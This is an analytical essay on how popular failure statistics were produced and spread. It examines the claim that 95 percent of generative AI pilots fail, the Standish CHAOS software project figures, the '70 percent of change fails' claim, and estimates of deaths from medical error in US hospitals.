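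The claim about zero return is the hardest to defend. According to the same chart, 40 percent of organizations had successfully implemented chatbots, so the claim can be true only if nearly all of them gained nothing. Challapally and colleagues argue that chatbots mainly make individuals more productive without improving profits. But they also quote a pharmaceutical company's head of procurement, who asks how to value a tool that helps a team work faster when revenue and measurable costs stay the same. Such a tool may well be worth its price, even if nobody can find the return in the accounts.

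In the report, companies that worked with an outside supplier reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and those that built their own tools about 33 percent. If these were success rates, the combined rate would be between 33 and 67 percent, above the 25 percent from the chart. "Deployment" may be an easier test than "successfully implemented". The two numbers may also be shares of all deployments, since they add up to 100 and one table in the report labels them that way. Estrada wrote that internal projects succeed "only one-third as often" as purchased tools, but 33 percent is about half of 67.

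### The criticisms

The most careful early critic was Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach (2025) wrote that he had read the report several times and still could not see where the 95 percent came from. He noticed that the interviewers had a question about measurable returns from generative AI, but the report does not give the answers. He would have expected the report to include them if 95 percent had been "none". He called on Project NANDA to release the full data or retract the report. He guessed that the researchers had done their best without fully appreciating academic standards.

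The study measured returns six months after a pilot. Challapally and colleagues concede that this may be too soon to judge complex systems, which would make success look rarer than it is. They also report that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, so many of these companies' projects would have been unfinished at six months. Because the research ended in June 2025, any pilot with a six-month return must have ended in 2024. The results therefore describe AI models that companies have long since replaced.

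BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) summarizes another complaint, that pilots without sustained profit gains counted as failures even if they did some good. This is a fair objection to the sentence about zero return, but less fair to the chart, whose definition also accepts a gain in productivity. However, the report does not say how large a gain had to be to count as "marked", as the definition requires.

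Critics also point to the researchers' interests. The report concludes that most AI tools fail because they don't learn or remember, recommends AI agents that do, and lists NANDA among the frameworks that will decide which suppliers succeed. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin, a podcaster at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, noted that all four authors worked on agent technology. Two were at MIT, one was a product manager at Microsoft, and one had founded a startup. Raynovich, who runs the research firm Futuriom, calls the report "propagandized clickbait". Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, also mentions the possible incentive but sees no sign that the group skewed its results. Such an interest is a good reason to ask for the data, but it doesn't show that the researchers miscounted, and it doesn't change how serious the faults in the arithmetic are.

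Some of the critics' own evidence is no stronger. Raynovich argues that the 95 percent is impossible because Futuriom has collected more than 130 case studies in which companies report gains from AI. He admits that the collection favors successes, but it is also compatible with a 95 percent failure rate, since 2,600 companies trying AI would still produce 130 successes. Wiblin suggests that the headline should have been that a quarter of custom AI projects rapidly turn a profit and almost all workers at the companies use AI. The claim about profit relies on the same two or three organizations that he considers too few, and it treats "productivity and/or P&L" as profit. The claim about workers comes from a passage that gives 90 percent as the share of *companies* where some staff regularly use personal AI tools, but the chart next to it labels the figure as the share of *employees*.

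### The defense

The report calls its findings preliminary, describes its chart values as "directionally accurate", and warns that organizations willing to discuss AI may differ from those that decline. These cautions are sensible for an exploratory study, but Werbach objects that "95 percent are getting zero return" is an exact factual claim and can't be merely directional. The claim also appears in the first sentence of the summary. The word "preliminary" comes before it, but the other cautions are on later pages.

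The two MIT authors, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, did not respond to written questions about their methods in late 2025. In December, MIT's head of media relations, Kimberly Allen, confirmed that MIT researchers had taken part but described the report as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, said the group had posted it briefly to invite feedback.

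A looser defense is that the report reflected real concerns about the returns on AI. BigDATAwire writes that even some critics recognize companies' sense that returns have been slow. Werbach himself thinks there are good reasons to wonder whether generative AI earns enough to justify the investment. But a number can match people's experience and still be wrong, and that match may be why so few people checked this one.

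### From one article to common knowledge

Estrada's article came out early on August 18, 2025, under the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Estrada wrote that about 5 percent of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", a test found in neither of the report's definitions. The next day Fortune (2025) ran a second story about the same report, on the boom in personal AI tools at work. It was much more favorable to AI, and far fewer people remember it. By the following weekend, according to Raynovich, the claim filled his LinkedIn feed, and Forbes and Inc. had published their own headlines.

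People who wanted to check the number had trouble finding the report. Project NANDA's website offered a form instead of a file, and Werbach filled it in but received nothing. He later found a copy attached to someone else's post. Wiblin says no public copy existed when the story first spread widely. That may be slightly too strong, because the Internet Archive has records of the report on MIT's website from August 18 to September 16.

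Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies linked to AI fell that week. Kahn names two supposed reasons, the report and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that privately owned AI startups were in a bubble. Wiblin goes further and calls the claim a myth that "moved global markets". The report probably contributed, since traders were talking about it, but nobody can separate its effect from the effect of Altman's remark or of investors' existing nervousness. Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell.

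According to Wiblin, dozens of outlets repeated the 95 percent figure, including Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review. The claim changed as it spread. BigDATAwire's article on the criticisms opens by stating that 95 percent of pilots never make it to production. That November, Fortune (2025) wrote that, according to the MIT report, "fewer than 20 percent" of enterprise systems got beyond the pilot stage. In the report, 20 percent is the share of organizations that reached the pilot stage.

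MIT's name surely helped the claim spread. Most people called its source "the MIT study", as Wiblin admits he did, and pictured a peer-reviewed paper from a business school.

### Other failure rates for AI projects

Kahn reassured his readers that the 95 percent figure was "not all that different" from the results of earlier surveys, which had not worried investors. The earlier surveys measured different things, so their results can't confirm the 95 percent figure.

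One comes from the research and data company S&P Global (2025), which surveyed 1,006 managers and specialists in North America and Europe. Forty-two percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before they reached production, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Kahn reports this as 42 percent of generative AI *pilots*, which confuses companies with projects. S&P Global reports separately that the average organization scrapped 46 percent of its projects between the first trial and broad adoption. The two figures are close, but they could have differed. If four companies out of ten dropped 60 percent of their projects and the other six dropped 10 percent, 40 percent of companies would have abandoned most of their projects, but the average share abandoned would be 30 percent.

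The survey has "2025" in its name but ran from October 21 to November 25, 2024, according to S&P Global (2025).

A dropped pilot isn't always a bad result. Companies run pilots partly to find out cheaply which ideas don't work, and a firm that tries ten and keeps the best three may do better than one that tries two and keeps both. The same S&P Global survey could also have produced a positive headline, since 76 percent of organizations reported that generative AI had a positive impact on revenue growth. That figure deserves no more trust than the negative one. It is based on managers' impressions and had fallen from 81 percent. In addition, 46 percent of respondents whose organizations had invested in generative AI said it had not had a strong positive impact on any business goal.

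Kahn also says the consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots failed to reach production. He doesn't say how many companies Capgemini asked or how long it waited before counting a pilot as a failure. Reaching production is an easier test than having a marked effect on productivity or profit, because a company can put a tool into daily use and gain nothing from it. Given the date, many of the pilots probably used older kinds of AI.

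Reports that "more than 80 percent" of AI projects fail usually credit the research organization RAND, but RAND was citing other research and introduced the number with "by some estimates". Its own researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about *why* AI projects fail, which could not produce a failure rate. ITPro correctly describes the number as research that RAND cited, while Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presents it as RAND's own result. The two articles also disagree on the comparison that usually goes with the number. ITPro reports that AI projects fail at twice the rate of other technology projects, while Tom's Hardware compares them with technology startups, which fail for quite different reasons.

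RAND's source for the estimate, now widely cited as a research finding, may be another Fortune newsletter. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, refers to "a slew of recent surveys" in which business leaders put the failure rate at between 83 and 92 percent. He names none of the surveys and does not define failure. The newsletter is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company sells AI software and promises customers a benefit within 30 days or their money back, so a high failure rate among his competitors makes his offer more attractive.

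| Figure | Counted among | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent (Challapally and colleagues) | All organizations, including those with no pilot | No marked and sustained benefit from a task-specific tool |
| 42 percent (S&P Global) | Companies | Abandoned most AI projects before production |
| 46 percent (S&P Global) | Projects in the average organization | Scrapped between first trial and broad adoption |
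| 88 percent (Capgemini, according to Kahn) | AI pilots | Did not reach production |
| More than 80 percent (cited by RAND) | AI projects | Not defined |

### Returns in 2026

More recent evidence on returns still depends on what managers say. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of organizations reported that AI had affected their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. This is about seven times the 5 percent in the NANDA chart, but McKinsey asked about all kinds of AI and counted even small effects. Its respondents also come disproportionately from large companies, so the share among ordinary businesses could be much lower.

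The 37 percent figure is evidence against the claim that AI already pays off almost everywhere, because most organizations could not point to an effect on profit even after two more years of rapid progress in the models. It also makes "zero return" for 95 percent look implausible as a description of 2026. In January S&P Global (2026) reported that organizations with better results tend to measure them consistently and keep people involved in the work, and that rising costs are a major concern.

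Calculating a real failure rate would require a full list of pilots and someone to check the accounts at each deadline, but companies have little reason to let outsiders do this. Challapally told Estrada that the firms in the study were often reluctant to share their failure rates.

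## The Standish survey of software project failure

In the 1990s the Standish Group, an American research firm that also sells advice on running projects, complained that software managers covered up, ignored or explained away their failures, whereas bridge collapses are investigated and written up. It surveyed technology managers in 1994 and found that only 16.2 percent of software projects succeeded. That figure and later ones became the usual evidence for a "software crisis", and people now also cite them to put the 95 percent claim about AI pilots in perspective.

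### The 1994 survey

The full results are in the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995). Standish received answers from 365 executives in charge of information technology (IT), covering 8,380 applications. It also held four focus groups and some interviews. The executives worked in banking, retail, manufacturing, health care, government and other fields. Standish defined even a "small" company as one with at least $100 million in yearly revenue.

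Standish sorted the projects into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | Finished on time and on budget, with all the features in the original plan | 16.2 percent |
| Challenged | Finished and in use, but over budget, late and with fewer features than planned | 52.7 percent |
| Impaired | Cancelled during development | 31.1 percent |

These definitions don't cover a project that finishes on time and on budget but lacks one planned feature. Standish probably counted such projects as challenged, since the Standish Group's *CHAOS Summary 2009* (2009) defines that class with "and/or". If so, the class includes both a payroll system that arrived a week late and works perfectly, and one that cost three times its budget and does half of what the client ordered.

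Many people add the challenged and failed projects together. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, gives the total as "84% of projects fail or are significantly challenged", which people can easily shorten to "84 percent fail". Hartmann, in *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*, quotes the company's founder calling this habit "misleading", because a challenged project may still be valuable.

Standish also estimated that American companies and government agencies would spend $81 billion on cancelled software projects in 1995. It put all spending on software development at more than $250 billion, and applying its 31.1 percent cancellation rate to $250 billion gives $78 billion. Standish therefore seems to have assumed that a cancelled project uses about as much money as a finished one, although companies often cancel projects to avoid spending that much.

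### An overrun of 89 or 189 percent

The survey's other famous number is the cost of the projects that went wrong. Standish wrote that 52.7 percent of projects "will cost 189% of their original estimates". A project with a budget of $1 million would cost $1.89 million, an overrun of 89 percent. But the Standish Group's *Extreme Chaos* (2001) gives the 1994 figure as 189 percent *over* the estimates, which would bring the cost of the same project to $2.89 million.

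In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken, two researchers in Norway, recalculated the average from Standish's own table of overruns and got close to 89 percent. The table rules out the higher reading, 189 percent, in practice. Only 4.4 percent of the overruns were above 400 percent, and even if all the others were at the top of their bands, those few would have to average more than 1,900 percent to bring the overall figure to 189.

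Jørgensen and Moløkken checked 50 randomly chosen web documents that quoted Standish's 189 percent cost figure. Half gave it as a 189 percent overrun, and the other half gave it as 189 percent of the estimate or as an 89 percent overrun. Only three stated that it applied to challenged projects alone. One project cost about two and a half times its estimate, and a report on its performance used the mistaken figure to excuse this, since the industry average was supposedly worse.

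Even 89 percent is far above other researchers' findings. Three surveys from 1984 to 1992 found an average overrun of 33 or 34 percent. Those surveys included successful projects, which Standish left out of its average, but counting successful projects as having no overrun would lower Standish's figure only to about 75 percent.

### Why the later results are hard to compare

Standish has repeated the survey many times. *The Curious Case of the CHAOS Report 2009*, by Dominguez, lists the rounds up to 2008. The two rows for 2015 come from the Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015*.

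| Year | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 percent | 53 percent | 31 percent |
| 1996 | 27 percent | 33 percent | 40 percent |
| 1998 | 26 percent | 46 percent | 28 percent |
| 2000 | 28 percent | 49 percent | 23 percent |
| 2002 | 34 percent | 51 percent | 15 percent |
| 2004 | 29 percent | 53 percent | 18 percent |
| 2006 | 35 percent | 46 percent | 19 percent |
| 2008 | 32 percent | 44 percent | 24 percent |
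| 2015, judged by planned features | 36 percent | 45 percent | 19 percent |
| 2015, judged by satisfaction | 29 percent | 52 percent | 19 percent |

The success rate more than doubled between 1994 and 2002. The Standish Group (1999) credited the early part of this rise to smaller projects, better management and more use of standard components. That may be right, but the survey's definitions and sample also changed.

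In the 1990s Standish counted a project as failed if the company had cancelled it. By 2009 it also counted software that was delivered but never used. In 2015 Standish replaced planned features with customer satisfaction as a criterion for success. This lowered the success rate for the same projects by seven points, more than the rate had moved between any two consecutive surveys from 1998 to 2008.

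Standish conducted its first survey by mass mailing. By 2006 it was collecting data from about 3,000 members, who had to meet entry conditions and could see the results in return. Standish itself found the 1996 results odd, because cancellations had jumped from 31 to 40 percent while the average overrun had dropped from 189 to 142 percent. According to InfoQ, it held back the results while it looked for the reason.

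The average overrun then fell to 69 percent in 1998, and Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that companies could have improved so much in two years. Perhaps the 1994 and 1996 figures are percentages *of* the estimate and the later ones are percentages *over* it. In that case, the overruns would be 89, 42 and 69 percent, with no steady improvement.

People still compare survey rounds as if the definition of success had not changed. Arcidiacono (2026), in *Comparative research on IT project failure rates*, finds that the success rate has stagnated, at about 29 percent in the mid-2010s and 31 percent in 2020 to 2024. His table defines success as meeting time, budget and scope, but his earlier figures match the 2015 results that used satisfaction rather than scope. Judged by scope, the 2015 rate was 36 percent, so if the 31 percent refers to scope, success has fallen by five percentage points.

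### How Standish found its projects

Robert Glass, a veteran writer on software engineering, questioned the idea of a software crisis. In *IT Failure Rates* (2005), he guesses that most people in the field would say about 70 percent of projects fail. He cites a colleague's observation that such common knowledge usually traces back to very few sources, even when it appears to have many. He also knew of a similar case from the 1980s, when people cited a US government audit as proof of a software crisis until a researcher reread it and noticed that the auditors had studied projects already known to be failing.

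Jørgensen and Moløkken found a similar problem in a later edition of the Standish report, where Standish recalls contacting "a random sample of top IT executives, asking them to share failure stories". Choosing executives at random doesn't produce a random sample of projects if the executives then choose their worst ones. Glass thought this could badly bias the results, but he accepted that outsiders couldn't tell how much of the data came from that appeal.

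There is some reason to think that the survey data weren't all failure stories. The 365 respondents reported on 8,380 applications, an average of about 23 each, which is probably too many for all of them to have been failures. But the appeal for failure stories could have biased the survey in a milder way. Executives with a disaster to describe may have been more likely to reply, and those who replied may have judged their other projects more harshly.

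Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it had selected the projects and how it defined an overrun. Standish answered that describing its methods would be like giving its business away for free, and it did not explain how it defined an overrun. The two researchers concede that they can't prove the 1994 result wrong and that they had cited it uncritically in earlier work.

When Hartmann interviewed him in 2006, Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, denied asking for failed projects and called the sample representative. He said the first study was a broad mailing and "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level it received". But a low response rate makes a sample less likely to be random, because it leaves more room for non-response bias. His practice of paying respondents, which AI Impacts shares, is easier to defend.

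Johnson also said that Standish's methods had always been public, but that nobody outside could see the real data because companies provide it in confidence. Confidentiality is a good reason to remove the companies' names, but it doesn't explain why Standish would not tell researchers how it chose projects or what it meant by an overrun. Gordon Divitt, an executive who regularly attended Standish's events, added that participants had kept coming back for twelve years. That suggests they found the research useful, but most of them had no way to check its accuracy.

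### A test on 1,211 projects

Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef of VU University Amsterdam examined the survey without Standish's data. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), they applied the Standish definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects, which together cost hundreds of millions of euros. They concluded that the definitions are misleading and one-sided and corrupt good estimating, and that the resulting averages are meaningless.

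The definitions are misleading because "success" means only that a project met its original forecasts of cost, time and features. A project can therefore count as a success even if nobody likes the system, and as "challenged" if a very profitable system arrives a month late.

They are one-sided because a project is on budget if it costs the estimated amount *or less*. A manager who expects a cost of $3 million and spends $1 million has made a terrible forecast, but the project counts as on budget. A manager whose errors are small and fall equally on both sides will go over budget half the time. If errors in cost, time and features were equally balanced and had nothing to do with one another, the success rate would be:

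```
1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5 percent
```

In reality, late projects also tend to be expensive, so the rate for such a manager would be higher, up to 50 percent. Standish's 16.2 percent lies within that range. The success rate alone therefore can't show the industry was bad at estimating, although the large overruns in the same survey suggest many companies were.

The definitions corrupt good estimating because anyone whose work is judged by them has a reason to ask for too much time and money. Eveleens (2009), in *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*, a talk on the same research, compares three organizations:

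| Projects | What they forecast | Median error | Usual direction | Standish success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 867 | Cost | 233 percent | Far too high | 67 percent |
| 140 | Cost | 12 percent | Balanced | 59 percent |
| 121 | Duration | 21 percent | Too low | 5.8 percent |

The organization with by far the worst forecasts had the highest success rate. Its managers considered a project successful if it stayed within budget, and Eveleens blames this rule for their large safety margins. When he also included forecasts of features, the success rate of the organization with the best forecasts fell from 59 to 35 percent.

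An invented example shows both this problem and the trouble with averages. Two firms each complete ten projects. Every project costs $1 million, takes ten months and includes all the planned features. One firm estimates carefully, and its estimates are slightly too low for five projects and slightly too high for the other five. The other firm pads its estimates by doubling every one.

| | Careful firm | Padding firm |
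|---|---|---|
| Cost estimates | Five of $0.9 million, five of $1.1 million | Ten of $2 million |
| Time estimates | Five of 9 months, five of 11 months | Ten of 20 months |
| Projects within both estimates | 3 | 10 |
| Successful | 30 percent | 100 percent |
| Challenged | 70 percent | 0 percent |
| Total of cost estimates | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total cost | $10 million | $10 million |

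The careful firm's clients can plan well because the errors in its cost estimates cancel out exactly. The padding firm's clients set aside $10 million that they don't need and may turn down other good projects as a result. Yet the padding firm has a perfect record, while the careful firm's overruns look like evidence of a software crisis.

A survey of both firms would show a success rate of 65 percent, which is not the rate at either firm. If the careful firm started doubling its estimates too, the rate would rise to 100 percent, though no project had become cheaper or faster. Some of the improvement since 1994 could have happened this way, but outsiders can't tell how much without the original estimates.

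Standish knew about padded estimates. In its 1999 report, it wrote that IT executives kept saying they had made their best estimate, doubled it, added some more and still missed. Johnson told Cook (2007), in *How to Spot a Failing Project*, that only 3 percent of projects with labor costs above $10 million succeed, and he suspected that the successful ones had overestimated their budgets. He told Hartmann that Standish watches for padding, but did not explain how.

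The projects Eveleens and Verhoef studied came from a small number of organizations, so their work doesn't provide a better failure rate for the industry. But they are enough to show that bad forecasters can rank above good ones under Standish's definition.

Standish has since accepted part of the criticism and changed its definition of success. Its spokeswoman Jennifer Lynch explained in InfoQ's *Standish Group 2015 Chaos Report* (2015) that Standish had seen many projects that met all three of the old tests but brought no value or left their users unsatisfied. The new definition makes "success" less misleading, but projects must still meet their time and cost estimates, so padding those estimates still makes a project more likely to count as a success.

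### What other researchers have found

Overruns are common, but most are much smaller than the 1994 survey suggested. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60 to 80 percent of projects took more work or time than planned, with an average overrun of 30 to 40 percent. However, Arcidiacono cites research by Flyvbjerg and Gardner showing that IT projects have "fat tails", which means that extreme overruns are more common than the average suggests.

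Overruns also don't always mean someone made a mistake. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that a project with a large overrun is almost never quite the one people first costed, because the design has changed along the way. The client has still paid more than the approved budget, but may have received something better.

Reported success rates depend heavily on who defines success. *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008), based on global web surveys in 2005 and 2007, concludes that most projects deliver and that talk of a crisis is perhaps exaggerated, though the failure rate is still arguably high. When Ambysoft let respondents apply their own definition, about 70 percent of projects counted as successful among those using agile methods, which build software in small steps. In December 2025 the PMI, a professional body for project managers, reported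 from a study of more than 5,800 professionals that only half of projects succeed.

The most favorable result comes from Varajão and Trigo's *Assessing IT Project Success*, which surveyed 193 people, mostly project managers. On a seven-point scale of overall success, 90 percent rated their project above the midpoint. But they were judging their own work, and the survey covered only completed projects, so it left out every cancellation. Varajão and Trigo also looked for harder evidence and found that 86 percent of clients had later bought support or another project from the same supplier. Ratings of success correlated much more strongly with benefits to the client (0.75) than with keeping to the budget (0.36), which supports Eveleens and Verhoef's complaint that the Standish definition leaves out most of what people mean by success.

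### Why the number lasted

The 1994 result was simple and early, and it had no real rival. The older surveys of overruns had covered 23 organizations, 191 projects and 89 projects, while Standish's covered thousands of applications. Standish also kept publishing new rounds, so anyone who wanted a recent figure could find one. A large sample makes a number look authoritative, but Jørgensen and Moløkken warn that it does not remove bias.

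The figure was also useful to people with something to sell. Standish's 2015 report advertises its service for breaking large projects into small ones. Mountain Goat Software's *Agile Succeeds Three Times More Often Than Waterfall* quotes Standish calling the agile process "the universal remedy" for failed software projects. Scrum.org, which promotes an agile method, makes a bolder claim in *Large Scale Agile and Scrum vs. Waterfall* (2015), that agile is six times more successful, based on success rates of 18 and 3 percent for large projects. Agile may well work better, but agile teams change their plans as they go, which makes it harder to say what they originally promised. Johnson called this a good question when Hartmann raised it.

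Academics also found the number useful. A paper proposing a better way to manage software is more persuasive if it opens with a crisis, and a reviewer is unlikely to object to a well-known statistic. Authors could repeat it in good faith, as Jørgensen and Moløkken once did.

People who want to calm fears of failure now also cite the figure. Goedecke, a blogger, answers the claim about AI pilots by citing a 61 percent failure rate for ordinary IT projects from the 2015 report, and 98 percent for large, complex ones. The 98 percent consists of 56 percent that failed and 42 percent that were challenged. For all projects in 2015, adding these two categories gives 64 or 71 percent, depending on the definition. Under either definition, the total counts useful systems that arrived late as failures, so it is a poor benchmark for AI tools that brought no benefit.

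### What would have settled the argument

Standish could have ended much of the dispute by publishing its questionnaire, the number of people it invited and the project data without company names. Researchers could then have checked whether the request for failure stories had affected the results, instead of having to argue about the meaning of one sentence.

A fairer measure would also count overestimates as errors. For example, Standish could have reported the share of projects that came within 15 percent of their estimates in either direction, and counted cancelled projects separately. In the invented example, the careful firm would score 100 percent and the firm that pads its estimates would score zero.

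The 1994 report printed its definition in full, so anyone with a company's old estimates and final costs could also have tested it without Standish's help before quoting the results. Eveleens and Verhoef published their test sixteen years after the survey.

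## Failure rates for organizational change and deaths from medical error

Unlike the Standish figures, which came from a survey, the similar claim that 70 percent of organizational change programs fail began as a guess. Such a program might merge two departments, change how a company handles orders or reorganize the whole firm. In *We found the real reason 70% of transformations fail*, Dhar, Ellmer and Jameson (2026) put the failure rate at "around 70%" without giving a source, and add that it has not improved in decades. All three work at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on such programs. Another BCG article gives a failure rate of 50 percent, or 75 percent for more complex and ambitious programs.

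### Following the 70 percent back to 1993

In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes of Brighton Business School examined five published versions of the claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* names the five sources as Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria, John Kotter, the consulting firms Bain and McKinsey, and Michael Hammer and James Champy.

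Most people cite Beer and Nohria, who wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2000, "The brutal fact is that about 70% of all change initiatives fail." They gave no data or reference. Hughes (2022), in *How Studying Organizational Change Lost Its Way*, suspects that academics assumed the evidence was in a book Beer and Nohria published the same year. The book doesn't contain it, and in his own chapter Beer complains of a "paucity of knowledge about change".

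Kotter's 1995 article has "Why Transformation Efforts Fail" in its title but gives no failure rate. Kotter wrote that a few of the efforts he had watched were very successful, a few were utter failures, and most fell in between, "with a distinct tilt toward the lower end of the scale". A reader could get almost any failure rate from that, depending on how many of the cases in between count as failures.

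The oldest of the five is Hammer and Champy's 1993 book on reengineering, which means redesigning a company's processes from scratch. According to the website Reliamag, they wrote that between 50 and 70 percent of reengineering efforts did not achieve the intended results, and called this an "unscientific estimate". By 1995 Hammer was writing that reengineering has no inherent failure rate. Beer and Nohria's version gives only the upper figure, without a caveat, and applies it to every kind of change. Nobody has shown that they took the number from Hammer and Champy, but no earlier source has turned up.

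The magazine strategy+business later wrote that studies in the early 1990s had *established* that at least 70 percent of reengineering initiatives made things worse. That is a much stronger claim than saying they missed their targets, since a company that aimed to save $10 million and saved $6 million is still better off. Reliamag also found a writer who multiplied $1.3 trillion of yearly spending on digital transformation by 70 percent to get a loss of $900 billion. As with Standish's estimate for cancelled software, the calculation is right only if every failed program wastes its entire budget.

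Hughes's debunking was itself later cited as evidence for the claim. In 2018 the editors of a special issue of the journal Human Relations invited papers on why change fails, and cited Beer and Nohria for the assumption that it usually does. When the issue came out in 2021, they dropped that reference and instead cited Hughes's 2011 paper four times, once for the statement that "the majority of change initiatives fail in some way". Hughes asked for a correction, but the journal refused because, it said, an article can always be interpreted in more than one way.

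Entrepreneur's *Debunked* blames the number's popularity on consulting firms, which can use a high failure rate to persuade clients that they need help. Hughes suggests that it goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when American companies were losing ground to Japanese ones and many people blamed managers. In his account, business professors then described change under managers as failing and offered change under *leaders* as the cure. He presents this as only one possible explanation, and it would be hard to test. Either account could explain why the number is popular, but neither shows that the true rate is lower.

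Hughes doubts that a general failure rate means anything, though he did not find that most change succeeds. His reason is that the result depends on what counts as a change, whom the researcher asks and when. A company that merges two offices might have higher costs and half its staff wanting to leave after one year, but lower costs and no more complaints after three. The finance director and the staff could also disagree at either date about whether the merger had succeeded.

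A Bain survey shows how much the failure rate depends on the definition of failure. In 2016, Bain asked 250 large companies about their change projects. Twelve percent had met or exceeded their goals, 50 percent had settled for "a significant dilution of results", and 38 percent had produced less than half of the expected results. An O'Reilly book begins its account of the survey by stating that 88 percent of change initiatives fail, which counts both of the last two groups as failures. Counting only the projects that produced less than half of the expected results gives a failure rate of 38 percent.

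Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?* (2026) describes a similar case in manufacturing, where authors give failure rates of 70 or 90 percent for Lean, a method of cutting waste. The evidence for these figures is also weak, yet they still get through peer review.

### From hospital records to a national total

Deaths are easier to count than failed reorganizations, because a death is a definite event and hospitals keep records. Researchers used those records to estimate deaths from medical error, but problems arose when they decided which deaths an error had caused and extrapolated the result to a whole country.

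The first famous estimate appeared in November 1999 in the National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. It put deaths from medical error in American hospitals at between 44,000 and 98,000 a year. The two ends of the range come from two studies of adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness itself. One study used records from New York in 1984, and the other used records from Colorado and Utah in 1992. Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, chose a representative sample of hospitals in Colorado and Utah and then picked 15,000 discharges at random, so the sampling within those states was good.

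The Institute applied the results to all US hospital admissions in 1997. New York's figures give the upper end:

```
33.6 million admissions
× 3.7 percent with an adverse event
× 13.6 percent of those events fatal
× 58 percent of events preventable
= about 98,000 deaths
```

One passage of the Institute's report gives an adverse event rate of 2.9 percent for New York and 3.7 percent for Colorado and Utah, but the New York results produce 98,000 deaths only with 3.7 percent. The lower estimate of 44,000 is harder to reproduce, because the same multiplication for Colorado and Utah, with 2.9, 6.6 and 53 percent, gives about 34,000. A preventable share of 68 percent would give 44,000, so perhaps fatal events there were preventable more often than other events.

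The calculation assumes that the whole country resembled New York in 1984, or Colorado and Utah in 1992. It also depends on reviewers' opinions about what was preventable. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of the Institute's evidence, found good support for the rate of adverse events but much less for the number of preventable deaths. The original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event or formally tested whether these judgments were reliable.

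A comparison with other causes of death made the range more striking. *An Epidemic of Errors*, a US government page, says that even the lower estimate of 44,000 would make medical error the eighth leading cause of death, ahead of motor vehicle accidents (43,458), breast cancer (42,297) and AIDS (16,516). An estimate of 43,000 would have put it behind motor vehicle accidents.

### A quarter of a million deaths

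Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, raised the estimate to 251,454 deaths a year, which would make error the third leading cause of death after heart disease and cancer. The two Johns Hopkins University researchers applied the death rate from each of four studies published after the Institute's report to the 35.4 million US hospital admissions of 2013, then averaged the results. They collected no new data. The four studies came from HealthGrades (a company that markets hospital ratings), the Inspector General of the US health department, and research teams led by Classen and Landrigan.

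| Study | Admissions | Deaths after adverse events | Share of events treated as preventable | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGrades | 37 million | 389,576 | All | 251,454 |
| Inspector General | 838 | 12 | 44 percent | 219,579 |
| Classen's team | 795 | 9 | All | 400,201 |
| Landrigan's team | 2,341 | 14 | 63 percent | 134,581 |

The HealthGrades total equals the average of all four only by coincidence. The HealthGrades row is also inconsistent, because 389,576 deaths among 37 million patients would be 1.05 percent, while Makary and Daniel use a rate of 0.71 percent.

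The other three studies found 35 deaths in nearly 4,000 admissions. By the shares in the table, only about 23 of those deaths were preventable. The Conversation's *Deadly medical errors are less common than headlines suggest* objects to extrapolating so far from so few cases. Chance has a large effect on numbers this small. If the Inspector General's sample had included 7 deaths instead of 12, its national total would have been about 128,000, and with 20 deaths it would have been about 366,000.

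*Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) describes other problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. Shojania and Dixon-Woods edited a leading journal on patient safety, so they had no obvious reason to play down the subject. The studies of patient records were designed to measure how often care harms patients, and had no stated method for deciding whether the harm caused a later death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give the example of an intensive care patient with failing organs who gets a rash from an antibiotic that the hospital should have known to avoid. The rash is a preventable adverse event, but if the patient dies of organ failure a week later, the antibiotic probably didn't cause the death.

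The samples also didn't represent all hospital patients. The Inspector General looked only at patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. About a tenth of American hospital stays are for childbirth, and applying elderly patients' risk of death to healthy women having babies makes the total too high.

HealthGrades had plenty of cases, but it estimated deaths indirectly, by counting complications such as infections and multiplying them by an estimate of how many deaths each kind causes. Those estimates may be too high, because patients who catch infections in hospital are often sicker to begin with. In one analysis that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, patients who developed a common bowel infection had an 8 percent risk of death before they caught it, compared with 1.8 percent for other patients.

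Comparing the estimate with an independent upper limit, as Max Singer did for thefts by heroin addicts, would have raised doubts. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so 251,454 deaths from error would be more than a third of them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *‘Medical errors are the third leading cause of death’ and other statistics* (2023) criticizes reporters for not making this comparison.

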